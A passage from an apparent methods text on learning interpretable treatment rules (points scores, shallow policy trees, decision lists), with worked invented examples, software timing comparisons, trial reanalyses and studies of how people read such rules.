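4. Divide the cutoff by the same amount, and treat patients whose points exceed it.

In an invented example, analysts learn a policy that gives a drug to patients who score above 1.6. The score adds 0.05 for each year of age over 55, 0.70 for diabetes, 0.65 for smoking and 0.80 for a previous heart attack. The analysts let one point represent 0.5, the amount added by ten years of age over 55.

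| Characteristic | Contribution | Divided by 0.5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 50–59 (counted as 55) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Age 60–69 (counted as 65) | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Age 70–79 (counted as 75) | 1.00 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Diabetes | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Smoking | 0.65 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Previous heart attack | 0.80 | 1.6 | 2 |

The cutoff becomes 1.6 / 0.5 = 3.2, so patients need 4 points to get the drug. A 65-year-old smoker with diabetes has an exact total of 0.50 + 0.70 + 0.65 = 1.85, above 1.6, so he gets the drug under the original rule. Rounding lowers the weights for diabetes and smoking by a combined 0.35, which leaves him with only 3 points, so he does not get it under the rounded rule.

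Age bands can also change the recommendation in the other direction, from no drug to drug. A 70-year-old woman with a previous heart attack has an exact total of 0.75 + 0.80 = 1.55 and should not get the drug, but her age band is scored as 75, which gives her 4 points instead of the 3 she would have had at 69.

Lowering the cutoff to 3 points would restore the drug for the smoker with diabetes. It would also give the drug to a 65-year-old whose only risk factor is a past heart attack and whose exact total is 1.30. Smaller units work better. If one point represents 0.25, diabetes, smoking and a heart attack are worth 3 points each, each decade of age is worth 2, and the cutoff is 7. The smoker now has 8 points and gets the drug. The 70-year-old has 7 and still gets the drug when she should not, because the error comes from her age band.

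Rounding the weights can shift a patient's total by up to half a point for each characteristic, so totals can shift more in longer scores. When the total estimates the treatment effect, rounding often does little harm, because patients near the cutoff have little to gain or lose from a change in treatment. If the weights came from a direct search, patients near the cutoff may still have much to gain or lose. In both cases, analysts should estimate the value of the rounded rule, because clinicians will use that rule.

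Integer optimisation avoids rounding. Analysts still have to choose the bands, but they allow only whole-number weights from the start, say from −5 to 5, and search for the combination with the highest estimated value. The search can choose weights that work well together, whereas rounding treats each weight separately. With five characteristics there are 161,051 combinations for each cutoff, which a computer can check one by one. With 20 there are about 7 × 10²⁰, so the software has to rule out whole groups of combinations by showing that none of them can beat the best score found so far.

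## Shallow trees

A shallow tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions with a treatment at each end. Most questions, such as "Is the patient over 60?", compare one characteristic with a cutoff, and the answer determines which question comes next. The tree's depth is the largest number of questions that any patient faces. A tree of depth two has up to three questions and four ends, but each patient answers at most two questions.

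### Three trees that look alike

Analysts use trees of this shape for three purposes. A prediction tree sorts patients into groups with different outcomes. A causal tree sorts them into groups with different treatment effects. A policy tree assigns a treatment to each group, and analysts choose its questions to give the highest estimated value. The diagrams can look the same, so readers can easily mistake a causal tree for advice on treatment.

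Suppose half of the patients in a trial recover without a drug, and the drug raises the recovery rate by 8 percentage points on average. Each kind of tree may use only one of these questions.

| Question | Share answering yes | Recovery without the drug, yes / no | Effect of the drug in points, yes / no | Tree that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient frail? | 50% | 30% / 70% | +8 / +8 | Prediction |
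| Is blood pressure high? | 50% | 50% / 50% | +15 / +1 | Causal |
| Does the patient carry a certain gene variant? | 10% | 50% / 50% | −10 / +10 | Policy |

The prediction tree splits on frailty, a strong prognostic factor, although the drug helps frail and other patients equally. The causal tree splits on blood pressure, which accounts for the most variation in effect across all patients. The effect differs more between carriers of the variant and everyone else, but there are too few carriers for that split to account for as much variation. The drug helps both blood-pressure groups, so a doctor following the causal tree would treat everyone, and 58% would recover. The policy tree splits on the variant, because withholding the drug from carriers raises the recovery rate to 59%.

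A drawback to the drug can change which split is best. If its side effects are as bad as losing 5 points of recovery, treating everyone gives a net gain of 3 points, treating only non-carriers gives 4.5, and treating only patients with high blood pressure gives 5. The policy tree would then use blood pressure too.

Some earlier methods estimated outcomes and chose treatments within a single tree. Amram, Dunn and Zhuo (2020) object that readers of such a tree cannot easily tell which questions matter for the treatment and which only improve the predictions. In their simulations, these combined trees learned slowly when the prognostic pattern was complicated, even if a single cutoff determined the best treatment. Policy trees that started from doubly robust scores did not have this problem, and their performance depended on the pattern of treatment effects rather than the prognostic pattern.

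### Greedy and exact search

A greedy search for a tree picks the best first question as if it were the only one, keeps it, and then picks the best question for each of the two resulting groups. Like a greedy search for a decision list, it can miss characteristics that matter only in combination.

In another invented trial, a drug helps only patients who have both of two markers, A and B, or neither. The trial has 100 patients with each combination of markers.

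| Patients | Recoveries per 100, control | Recoveries per 100, drug |
|---|---|---|
| Both markers | 50 | 60 |
| Neither marker | 50 | 60 |
| Only A | 50 | 40 |
| Only B | 50 | 40 |

Of the 400 patients, 200 recover whether everyone gets the drug or nobody does. Splitting on marker A does not help. Of the 200 patients who have it, 100 recover on the drug (60 + 40) and 100 on control (50 + 50), and the totals are the same for the 200 who lack it. Splitting on marker B does not help either, so a greedy search stops and gives everyone the same treatment.

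Forcing the search to continue rarely helps. In real data, it would first ask about whichever characteristic happened to look best by chance. With 20 characteristics, it would choose A or B only about one time in ten. After any other first question, no second question gains anything either.

An exact search considers every tree of the chosen depth. At depth two, it finds the tree that splits on A first and then on B in both branches. Patients whose markers agree get the drug, the others get control, and 220 recover.

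Computers do this with a recursion. Each patient *i* has a reward *r*(*i*, *a*) for each treatment *a*, usually a doubly robust score. Let *R*_d(*G*) be the highest total reward that a tree of depth *d* can achieve for a group *G*. Then

*R*₀(*G*) = the maximum, over treatments *a*, of the sum of *r*(*i*, *a*) for patients in *G*

*R*_d(*G*) = the maximum, over questions, of *R*_{d−1}(patients answering yes) + *R*_{d−1}(patients answering no)

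In the example, the best one-question tree for the 200 patients with marker A splits on B and gives 60 + 50 = 110 recoveries. The best one for the 200 patients without A also gives 110, for a total of 220.

The recursion saves work because the best question in one branch does not depend on the other branch. With 20 yes-or-no characteristics, the search tries 20 × (19 + 19) = 760 combinations of first and second questions instead of all 20 × 19 × 19 = 7,220 depth-two trees.

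Continuous characteristics take more computation because every value in the data is a possible cutoff. With *n* patients and *p* characteristics, there are up to *n* × *p* possible splits. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the running time by roughly that number, so the running time for a tree of depth *d* grows roughly as (*n* × *p*)^*d*.

A hybrid search is a compromise that looks one step ahead. It finds the best depth-two tree, keeps only the first split, and repeats the process in each of the two resulting groups. It would find the right first split in the two-marker example and takes far less time than an exact search at depth three or more.

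A tree found by exact search still has an optimistic in-sample value estimate. The estimate is at least as high as that of any greedy tree of the same depth, so analysts need fresh data or cross-fitting just as much.

### Software for finding the best tree

The package policytree, written for the statistical language R, applies the recursion to the policy-learning method of Athey and Wager. Cussens, Hatamyar and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees*, compared it with their own replacement, fastpolicytree. These are average times for simulated trials with ten continuous characteristics and two treatments:

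| Patients | Depth | policytree | fastpolicytree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 0.18 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 2,000 | 2 | 2.8 seconds | 1.0 second |
| 500 | 3 | 9.4 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 2,000 | 3 | 9.3 hours | 47 minutes |

Doubling the number of patients from 1,000 to 2,000 made policytree take about four times as long at depth two and about eight times as long at depth three, as the formula predicts. If adding a fourth level slowed the search for 2,000 patients as much as adding the third did, a depth-four search would take about 12 years.

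Both packages find trees with the same estimated value, but fastpolicytree avoids much of the computation, partly by using bounds. Changing a question from "over 60" to "over 61" moves only the 61-year-olds to the other branch. The best total reward can then rise by at most the sum of the gaps between each of those patients' highest and lowest rewards. If even that rise would leave the total below that of the best tree found so far, the program skips the new cutoff.

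The package also caches results. Patients with both markers A and B form the same group whichever marker comes first in the tree, so it finds the best subtree for that group once and stores it.

Cussens and colleagues report that fastpolicytree cut the time for a depth-three search with 2,000 patients and three treatments from 12 hours to 14 minutes, a speed-up of nearly 50 times. At depth two with continuous characteristics, it was only about two to six times as fast. The largest gains came with yes-or-no characteristics. With 60 of these and 10,000 patients, the time for a depth-three search fell from 41 minutes to about 5 seconds.

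An analyst who fits a single depth-two tree to a trial will barely notice the difference in speed. Speed matters more when checking whether a tree is stable, because that requires refitting it many times. At the speeds in the table, refitting a depth-three tree to 2,000 resamples of a 500-patient trial would take 13 days with policytree and 38 hours with fastpolicytree.

Users of policytree can also save time by considering only every tenth cutoff, although this may miss the best tree. In depth-two simulations with 1,000 patients, Cussens and colleagues found that this typically changed the estimated value by 0.005 or less, for an outcome with a standard deviation above 1. With 10,000 patients or more, the difference was too small to show in three decimal places.

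Optimal Policy Trees, the method of Amram and colleagues, replaces the exhaustive search with coordinate descent so that it can handle deeper trees. It improves one question at a time, holding the others fixed, and stops when no such change raises the estimated value. It can therefore miss the best tree. In the two-marker example, a search that starts from a tree with only irrelevant questions would stop there, because changing any one of them to A or B gains nothing.

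Amram and colleagues, who work at the company Interpretable AI, compared coordinate descent with greedy policy trees in simulations with 100 to 5,000 patients. When one cutoff determined the best treatment, both methods found it with relatively few patients. When the effect depended on the sum of five characteristics, coordinate descent had clearly lower regret.

Dynamic programming also guarantees finding the best tree. Like the recursive search, it solves each branch separately, but it uses better bounds, caching and a special routine for the last two levels. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović, 2023) presents STreeD, a general program of this kind. The paper tests it on simulated data and on data about the anti-clotting drug warfarin, which cover 3,367 patients and 29 yes-or-no characteristics,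 with trees up to five levels deep. STreeD found the best trees orders of magnitude faster than an older recursive search or a general-purpose optimiser.

STreeD accepts only yes-or-no characteristics, so analysts have to choose the possible cutoffs in advance, and the tree is the best one only for those cutoffs. However, it can enforce a limit on how many patients get a scarce treatment. Under such a limit, treating more patients in one branch leaves fewer doses for the other. STreeD can therefore keep several candidate subtrees for each branch, from those that treat few patients to those that treat many, and then find the best combination within the limit.

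In a multiway tree, a question can have more than two answers. A question about cancer stage, for example, can have four branches, whereas a yes-or-no tree would need three questions to separate the stages. In *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)*, Drissi, Ettl and colleagues (2026) build such trees from whole paths, each running from the first question to a treatment. Their program selects a limited number of paths so that every person in the data follows exactly one. It starts with a few paths and adds others only if they could improve the result.

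Working with whole paths makes it easy to impose rules such as "never use these two characteristics together". Each characteristic appears at most once on a path, which keeps the path short. But analysts need to divide continuous characteristics into bands, and a question with many branches leaves fewer patients in each branch. Drissi and colleagues tried the method on airline seat prices, where it raised upgrade revenue per booking by 6.9% in a 17-week pilot. That result gives little evidence of how the method would perform with a few hundred trial patients.

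### Trees from two randomised trials

In *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning*, Alam, Kundu and Linero (2025) fitted causal trees to data from a trial of canagliflozin, a drug for type 2 diabetes. The 548 patients analysed took either the drug or a placebo. The outcome was the change in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous few months. The analysts first estimated each patient's treatment effect with a model that averages many trees, then searched for a single tree that separated patients with different estimated effects, using age, sex, race, ethnicity and HbA1c at the start of the trial.

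The main tree first splits patients by race, with White and Native American patients and those recorded as "other" in one branch, and Black, Asian, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients in the other. It then splits them by whether their HbA1c was above about 8.4% at the start. The estimated effect on HbA1c differed by 0.55 percentage points (95% credible interval 0.18 to 0.91) between patients in the first racial group with low HbA1c and those in the second with high HbA1c.

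There are reasons to doubt the racial grouping. Seven categories can be split into two groups in 63 ways, but sex can be split in only one, so race had many more chances to look important. White patients made up 384 of the 548, which left little data on most other groups. Alam and colleagues found that most of the variation linked to race was between White patients and everyone else. They count pooling the other races as an advantage, because the trial's planned subgroup analysis kept the races separate and could have missed such a difference. But nothing in the tree explains why Black, Asian and Pacific Islander patients should respond alike, and race may be a proxy for a variable the analysts did not include.

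Alam and colleagues also found a flaw in the most obvious criterion for choosing a causal tree, which is the expected variation in effect between groups. Uncertainty about a group's effect raises its expected squared distance from the average, so maximising this variation favours groups whose effects are poorly known. The best depth-two tree under this criterion split on ethnicity as well as race and HbA1c. When they removed the contribution of uncertainty, only race and HbA1c remained.

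Exact search made a modest difference. At depth three, the estimated effects varied about 7% more between the exact tree's groups than between the greedy tree's. In at least one case, the hybrid search found the same tree as the exact search.

Alam and colleagues explain how to derive a treatment policy by treating patients whose estimated benefit exceeds a threshold based on costs or the smallest worthwhile effect. They do not apply this method to the trial, so they do not estimate how much patients would gain if doctors followed a tree.

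The second example does allow a rough calculation. In *Discovering heterogeneous treatment effects on slope-based endpoints in chronic kidney disease trials*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from 815 patients in the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease study, which randomly assigned patients to a lower blood-pressure target or the usual one. The outcome was the yearly change, over three years, in eGFR, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter. Their causal tree splits patients only once, by whether their eGFR was above 34.32 at the start.

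| eGFR at the start | Yearly change, usual target | Yearly change, lower target | Benefit (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 34.32 | −3.54 | −2.44 | 1.10 (−0.41 to 2.39) |
| 34.32 or below | −4.27 | −4.00 | 0.27 (−0.97 to 1.41) |

Both estimates favour the lower target, so the question changes no decision if that target has no drawbacks. Giving it to everyone would slow the decline by about 0.64 units a year on average. But patients may need more drugs to reach a lower target. If that burden were judged as bad as an extra decline of 0.5 units a year, only the first group should have the lower target. After subtracting the burden, using the tree would then improve the average by about 0.13 units a year compared with giving everyone the lower target.

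Pan and colleagues call the evidence for a difference strong, based on an 81% probability that the first group benefits more. That leaves about one chance in five that it does not, and the two intervals overlap widely. They acknowledge that the difference is not significant by conventional standards and needs testing in a larger, independent dataset.

Their simulations suggest how large that dataset might have to be. In four settings, the treatment helped some patients and harmed others, and the average effects in the two groups differed by 0.4 units. With 800 patients, the method failed to detect any difference in 88% to 97% of simulated trials. With 2,000 patients, it still failed in 32% to 64%. When the true effect was the same for everyone, it never split the patients.

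### Why the first question keeps changing

Small changes in the data can change a tree's first split. Often several characteristics would work almost equally well there, and data from a few patients determine which one is chosen. The choice affects all later splits because they apply to different groups of patients.

In both trials, the tree changed with the data or the model used. Pan and colleagues divided their patients at random 100 times and built a tree from 60% of them each time. They got the tree in the table 48 times and one other tree 43 times, even though the method could use only a limited set of cutoffs. In the canagliflozin trial, Alam and colleagues kept the same data but replaced the model that estimated individual effects with a simpler regression. HbA1c then became the first split and race the second. The vasopressor tree for septic shock was even less stable, with its most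 common first split appearing in only about 20% of refits.

Trees that start with different questions can still recommend the same treatment for every patient. Asking about race and then HbA1c produces the same four groups as asking in the opposite order, provided the cutoffs match. In the GAIN data, however, some trees selected people who had finished high school and others selected people with children, which are quite different groups. A useful check is therefore to refit the tree to resampled data and count how often each patient's recommendation changes.

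Repeatedly dividing the same patients can also make a tree look better confirmed than it is. Pan and colleagues used the remaining 40% of patients in each division to re-estimate the benefits. Averaged over the 48 divisions that produced their tree, the benefits in the two groups were 0.99 and 0.21 in the larger parts and 1.10 and 0.27 in the smaller parts, a similarity they took as a sign of reproducibility. But a patient in the larger part of one division is often in the smaller part of another. Over many divisions, both averages come from much the same 815 people, so they would tend to agree even if the difference between the groups were due to chance.

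Trees found by exact search can still be unstable, because the search does not remove near-ties between trees. Limiting the characteristics and cutoffs that the search can use reduces the number of near-ties. Analysts can also choose a question that clinicians consider plausible when it performs about as well as the best-performing one, but they should do so before estimating the tree's value on fresh data.

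### What lists, scores and trees can express

Decision lists, linear scores and shallow trees can each express some patterns compactly and others only clumsily. In the table below, each clause of a decision list may use two characteristics, with one cutoff each. A, B, C and D are yes-or-no characteristics that count as 1 or 0 in a linear score.

| Treat if | Decision list | Linear score | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
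| A and B are both present | 1 clause | A + B > 1.5 | Depth 2 |
| A and B agree | 2 clauses | Impossible | Depth 2 |
| Age is above 50 and up to 70 | 2 clauses | Impossible without an extra term, such as age squared | Depth 2 |
| At least two of A, B and C are present | 3 clauses | A + B + C > 1.5 | Depth 3 |
| C and D are present, with A or B or both | 2 clauses | A + B + 2C + 2D > 4.5 | Depth 4 |
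| Age plus a marker level exceeds a total | Only approximate, in steps | Exact | Only approximate, in steps |

A linear score cannot represent the second pattern because it adds the markers' contributions. Patients with neither marker must score above the cutoff to get the drug. If A alone lowers the score to the cutoff or below, and B alone does too, then having both lowers it further, so patients with both cannot get the drug. An interaction term for A and B would solve this, but the analyst would have to know to include it.

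A decision list can express the same pattern as "If both markers are present, treat. Otherwise, if either is present, do not treat. Otherwise, treat." The greedy list search can find this list because it tests pairs of characteristics in a single clause, and treating only patients with both markers already raises recoveries in the invented trial from 200 to 210. A greedy tree search fails on the same data because it tests one characteristic at a time.

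Any depth-two tree can be rewritten as a list with at most three clauses, but not every such list can be rewritten as a depth-two tree, because the list can use six characteristics and the tree only three. Chiu makes a similar argument for unordered rule sets, using a pattern like the fifth one in the table. Two rules with three conditions each can describe the pattern, but a tree needs four levels because it has no compact way to represent "A or B" partway down a branch. Chiu concludes that trees deep enough to match rule sets would include many that nobody could interpret.

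But choosing from a smaller class of policies also makes the estimated value of the chosen policy less optimistic, so a depth-two tree may suit a small trial better than a three-clause list with six characteristics.

Policy trees are also slightly more flexible than causal trees of the same shape. Alam and colleagues note that a tree cannot divide patients into exactly two groups, those who are both Black and over 70 and everyone else. This is true if each leaf defines a separate group. A policy tree can still treat those patients differently from everyone else, because two of its three leaves can recommend the same treatment.

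In simulations by Amram and colleagues, policy trees reached zero regret with fewer patients than a causal forest when a single cutoff determined the best treatment. The forest learned faster when the treatment effect was a sum of five characteristics. When the effect depended on the squares of several characteristics, the trees' regret levelled off well above the forest's, even though the trees could be up to five levels deep.

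## Applying each kind of rule to a patient

The 1985 tamoxifen rule and the linear score from the same breast cancer trial both use a woman's age and her tumour's progesterone receptor (PR) level, but they lead to opposite recommendations for some women. The table shows both applied to two invented patients.

| Rule | Age 48, PR 5 | Age 35, PR 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision list | Meets both conditions: chemotherapy alone | PR is above 10: add tamoxifen |
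| The same rule as a tree | 50 or under, then PR 10 or under: chemotherapy alone | 50 or under, then PR above 10: add tamoxifen |
| Linear score | 48 + 7.98 × log(6) = 62.3, above 60: add tamoxifen | 35 + 7.98 × log(16) = 57.1, below 60: chemotherapy alone |

The 48-year-old meets both of the list's conditions, and being only two years below the age cutoff makes no difference. In the score, her age contributes 48 of the 60 points needed, and a PR level of about 3.5 would contribute the other 12. Her level is 5, so she gets tamoxifen.

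Under the list, the 35-year-old gets tamoxifen because her PR level is above 10, and she would get it at any age. Under the score, her youth offsets her PR level, and she would need a level of about 22 to reach the cutoff.

The rules also differ for women in their fifties with very low PR levels, who get tamoxifen under the list but not under the score.

Not all of this comes from the difference in form. The list that Zhang and colleagues later learned from the same trial has a PR cutoff of 3 instead of 10. The 48-year-old gets tamoxifen under that list, as she does under the score, and the 35-year-old gets it under both lists.

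Neither form includes the oestrogen receptor (ER), which the pooled tamoxifen trials showed to matter more than anything the two rules disagree about.

### What to measure and in what order

All three rules use age and PR level. With the list or the tree, a clinician who asks about age first can skip the PR test if the woman is over 50.

A clinician can sometimes apply a linear score without every measurement, too. PR can only add to a woman's total, so anyone over 60 gets tamoxifen whatever her PR level is. Points scores work the same way when every item adds points. In the earlier invented example, patients needed 4 points to get the drug. A 75-year-old with a previous heart attack already has 4, so nobody needs to ask about smoking or diabetes. A 55-year-old without a heart attack can reach 2 at most, so he doesn't need those questions either. The clinician can ask the questions in any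 order, starting with whatever is already in the notes.

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) argues that many methods for learning scores, trees and rule lists may produce transparent models that do not match the checklists in clinical guidelines. A checklist usually gives each item the same weight, and the paper cites research showing that equal weights can perform about as well as finely tuned ones when data are noisy. That research concerns prediction. Whether equal weights are good enough for choosing treatments depends on the effect modifiers, and analysts would have to estimate the value of the equal-weight rule to find out.

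### What to tell the patient

With the list or the tree, a doctor can give the 48-year-old a reason in one sentence: "You are 50 or under and your tumour has little progesterone receptor, and in the trial women like you did not seem to do better with tamoxifen." The patient can check both facts and ask how many such women were in the trial.

With the score, her doctor has less to tell her. "Your total is 62.3 and the cutoff is 60" is accurate but doesn't explain the recommendation. Adding that age supplied 48 of the points and PR the other 14.3 would be misleading, because most 48-year-olds with a lower PR level would have the same 48 points and a different recommendation. A better explanation compares her with other patients her age: "At your age, we add tamoxifen if the PR level is above about 3.5, and yours is 5."

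Neither sentence explains why the drug should work. Doctors do have such an explanation for hormone receptors. *Tree-based exploratory identification of predictive biomarkers in non-randomized data* says that cancer cells with these receptors respond to therapies that lower hormone levels or stop the hormone from acting on the cells. "Your tumour has the receptor that this drug blocks" is a reason based on how the drug works, and many experiments besides the trial support it. Under the 1985 rule, a woman over 50 gets tamoxifen because of her age alone, so the rule cannot be explained to her in this way.

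### What would reverse the recommendation

Patients often want to know how close the decision was. A clinician can answer by working out what would have to be different.

| Rule | Age 48, PR 5 | Age 35, PR 15 |
|---|---|---|
| List or tree | PR above 10, or age over 50 | PR of 10 or less |
| Linear score | PR below about 3.5, or age 45 or under | PR of about 22 or more, or age 38 or over |

A clinician can read these answers from the cutoffs in the list and the tree. No change in age would reverse the recommendation for the 35-year-old, because her PR level alone qualifies her for tamoxifen. With the score, the clinician has to solve an equation for each patient. For the 48-year-old, 7.98 × log(1 + PR) must be 12 or less, so log(1 + PR) must be 1.504 or less, which puts the upper limit for PR just under 3.5.

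These answers describe the rule but can easily be mistaken for facts about treatment. Under the depression list, a patient with a Hamilton anxiety score of 25 and a sleep disturbance score of 3 gets psychotherapy alone if the first clause does not apply. If a sleeping pill lowered the sleep score to 2, the recommendation would change to psychotherapy with nefazodone. But the trial compared treatments among patients with the scores they had when they enrolled, so it did not test whether lowering a patient's sleep score first would make the combination work better for that patient.

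### How readers misapply rules

The sleep example shows a common error, which is treating a characteristic in a rule as a cause. Trees make this error more likely because the characteristic at the top looks like the most important fact about the patient. An oncologist might infer from the 1985 rule that a low PR level stops tamoxifen from working, when PR was largely a proxy for ER. Readers could easily make the same mistake with the canagliflozin tree, which first divided patients by race.

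The typical mistake with a list is to look for any clause that fits instead of the first one that fits. A psychiatrist who sees an anxious patient with insomnia may go straight to the depression list's second clause and recommend psychotherapy, without checking the somatic anxiety and retardation scores that would have led to nefazodone. Readers can also misread "otherwise". In the 1985 rule, it covers women who fail at least one of its two conditions (age 50 or under and PR 10 or under), so it includes the 35-year-old even though she is young. A reader who takes "otherwise" to mean "over 50 and PR above 10" will find no recommendation for her.

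It is easy to make arithmetic mistakes when calculating a score by hand. Many calculators have one key for the natural logarithm and another, marked "log", for the logarithm to base 10. Pressing the wrong one gives the 48-year-old a total of 54.2 instead of 62.3 and removes tamoxifen from her recommendation. Software can do the sum, but the total will still be wrong if someone types 50 for a PR level of 5.

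A missing item is more dangerous because it may not look like an error. If a clerk enters the 48-year-old's missing PR result as 0, her total is 48 and she gets chemotherapy alone. In the invented points score, a 65-year-old smoker with a previous heart attack has 4 points and gets the drug, but he has only 3 if nobody recorded that he smokes. A clinician can guard against this by calculating the total twice, with the lowest and highest plausible values for the missing item. If both totals are on the same side of the cutoff, the missing value does not affect the treatment choice. A list or tree is safer because a clinician who reaches a question without an answer has to stop.

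The 48-year-old's higher total also does not mean that her cancer is more dangerous than the 35-year-old's, although readers used to risk scores may read it that way.

### Patients close to a cutoff

A woman with a PR level of 5 leaves the "chemotherapy alone" group when she turns 51, even if her tumour has not changed. All three kinds of rule have such boundaries. A linear score at least shows how far the patient's total is from the cutoff, whereas someone who reads only a tree's final leaf cannot tell whether the patient was 30 or 50.

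Published versions of the same rule sometimes differ at the cutoffs. Zhang and colleagues write the 1985 rule with "50 or under" and "10 or under", but the 2012 paper that introduced the linear score handles values exactly on a cutoff differently. A 50-year-old with a PR level of 5 therefore gets chemotherapy alone under one version and tamoxifen under the other.

Many patients can be close to a cutoff. Sauerbrei and colleagues (1999), in *Modelling the effects of standard prognostic factors in node-positive breast cancer*, reported PR levels for 686 German patients. A quarter had levels of 7 or less and 39% had levels below 20, so about one woman in seven was between 7 and 20. For these women, a modest laboratory error could change which side of the cutoff of 10 they fall on.

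How much a mistake near the cutoff matters depends on how the treatment effect changes with the patient's characteristics. Suppose a drug's benefit, in extra recoveries per 100 patients, is 60 minus the patient's age. The best cutoff is then 60, and giving the wrong treatment to a 59-year-old or a 61-year-old loses only 1 point of benefit. But if the benefit is 10 points for everyone up to 60 and −10 for everyone older, the best cutoff is still 60, and the same mistake loses 10 points. The rule is the same in both cases, and few trials are large enough to distinguish them. A clinician with no other information should still follow the rule near the cutoff, but has less reason to object if the patient prefers the other treatment.

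### Experiments on reading rules

Researchers have tested how easily people use different formats, though seldom with doctors. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, if-then rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions compare weighted sums with cutoffs. Participants had to classify a case, check whether a statement agreed with a model, and decide whether two models were equivalent. The experimenters recorded participants' accuracy, response time and confidence.

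The results favoured decision tables in which exactly one row applies to each case. The 1985 rule looks like this as a table:

| Age | PR level | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or under | 10 or under | Chemotherapy alone |
| 50 or under | Above 10 | Add tamoxifen |
| Over 50 | Any | Add tamoxifen |

This format removes two of the errors described above, because the order of the rows does not matter and there is no "otherwise" to interpret. It becomes hard to use with more characteristics, since a full table for four yes-or-no questions can need 16 rows.

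The participants were all business students who had never used any of the formats, and the cases were about credit scoring. Other studies do not clearly agree on a best format. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites one study in which people preferred trees to tables for games, and another in which people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from unordered rules than from an ordered list. The second result fits the problem of skipped clauses.

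Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, studied only trees. Their 69 participants were data-mining and artificial-intelligence researchers, university staff and students in Slovenia and Croatia. The trees classified animals and had between 3 and 11 leaves.

| Task | Correct answers | Average time, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 |
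| Check a statement against the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 |
| Explain a classification | 87.7% | 27.3 |
| Discover an unusual property of a class | 72.8% | 25.9 |

People could follow a branch to its end almost without error, but were much worse at drawing conclusions from the tree. Training helped mainly with the hard tasks. Data-mining experts explained 96% of classifications correctly, compared with 83% for students, and scored 89% on the discovery task, compared with 64%. Piltaver and colleagues conclude that surveys using only students could give biased results. Most doctors have no more training in reading trees than the students did.

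How far down the tree participants had to read to answer a question affected difficulty more than the number of leaves did. In the classification task, one extra level significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 comparisons. A lopsided tree in which most patients need only one test may therefore be easier to use than a balanced tree with the same number of leaves. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated a drawn tree 2.3 points more comprehensible than the same tree written as indented text.

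### What makes a rule slow to use

Lage and colleagues measured how much different kinds of complexity burden the reader. They recruited 900 lay people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take unusually long over an answer. The experiments were about aliens, so that participants would not rely on what they already knew. In the "clinical" version, participants used a set of rules to choose drugs for an alien's symptoms; in the other, they chose recipes.

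| Change | Extra seconds, clinical | Extra seconds, recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line in the rules | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more newly defined concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Asking a "what if" question instead of asking for a recommendation | 21.0 | 13.7 |

A newly defined concept is a name for a combination of conditions, which the rules then use in place of the conditions themselves. Such names made the rules look tidier, but participants were 13 seconds faster in the clinical version when the conditions were written out in full wherever they applied. A card for the 1985 rule should therefore say "50 or under and PR 10 or under" rather than define a "low-benefit group" at the top and refer to it below. Composite scores such as "somatic anxiety" may similarly slow a clinician who does not use them regularly.

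Participants took longer to apply longer rules but were not significantly less accurate, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed. They were less accurate on "what if" questions, which asked whether changing one of the alien's symptoms would change whether the recommendation was right. In the clinical version of the length experiment, the odds of answering these questions correctly were about three quarters lower than when participants worked out a recommendation themselves. Patients may ask their doctor a similar question, about what would have changed the advice, so it could be useful to print the answers with the rule.

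In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 participants to run models by hand and answer "what if" questions. They found a similar pattern, with accuracy falling as the number of operations rose. The 1985 rule takes at most two comparisons, while the linear score takes five operations: add 1 to the PR level, take the logarithm, multiply by 7.98, add the age and compare the total with 60.

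### Seeing how a model works and noticing its mistakes

Supporters of interpretable rules expect clinicians to notice when a recommendation is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar expectation in four experiments with 3,800 lay participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight characteristics, and its weights were either shown or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the models predicted the same prices for nearly all of them, so only the presentation differed.

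As expected, participants who saw the weights of the two-characteristic model were best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw the eight-characteristic black box, and they were no better at catching errors. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see this weight corrected the price less than those who could not.

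Based on the later experiments, the researchers think that the model's visible details had distracted people from the apartment itself. In one experiment, people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In another, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

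Anyone can see that an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms is odd. A patient whom a treatment rule does not suit may look ordinary, and the fact that matters may be missing from the rule, as ER status was in 1985. Doctors might do better than these participants because they have knowledge the participants lacked, or worse because they have less time and no price to compare with their estimate. The experiment is still a reason to form a view of the patient before looking up the recommendation, and to print next to the rule which kinds of patient the trial excluded.

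### Following a rule and overriding it

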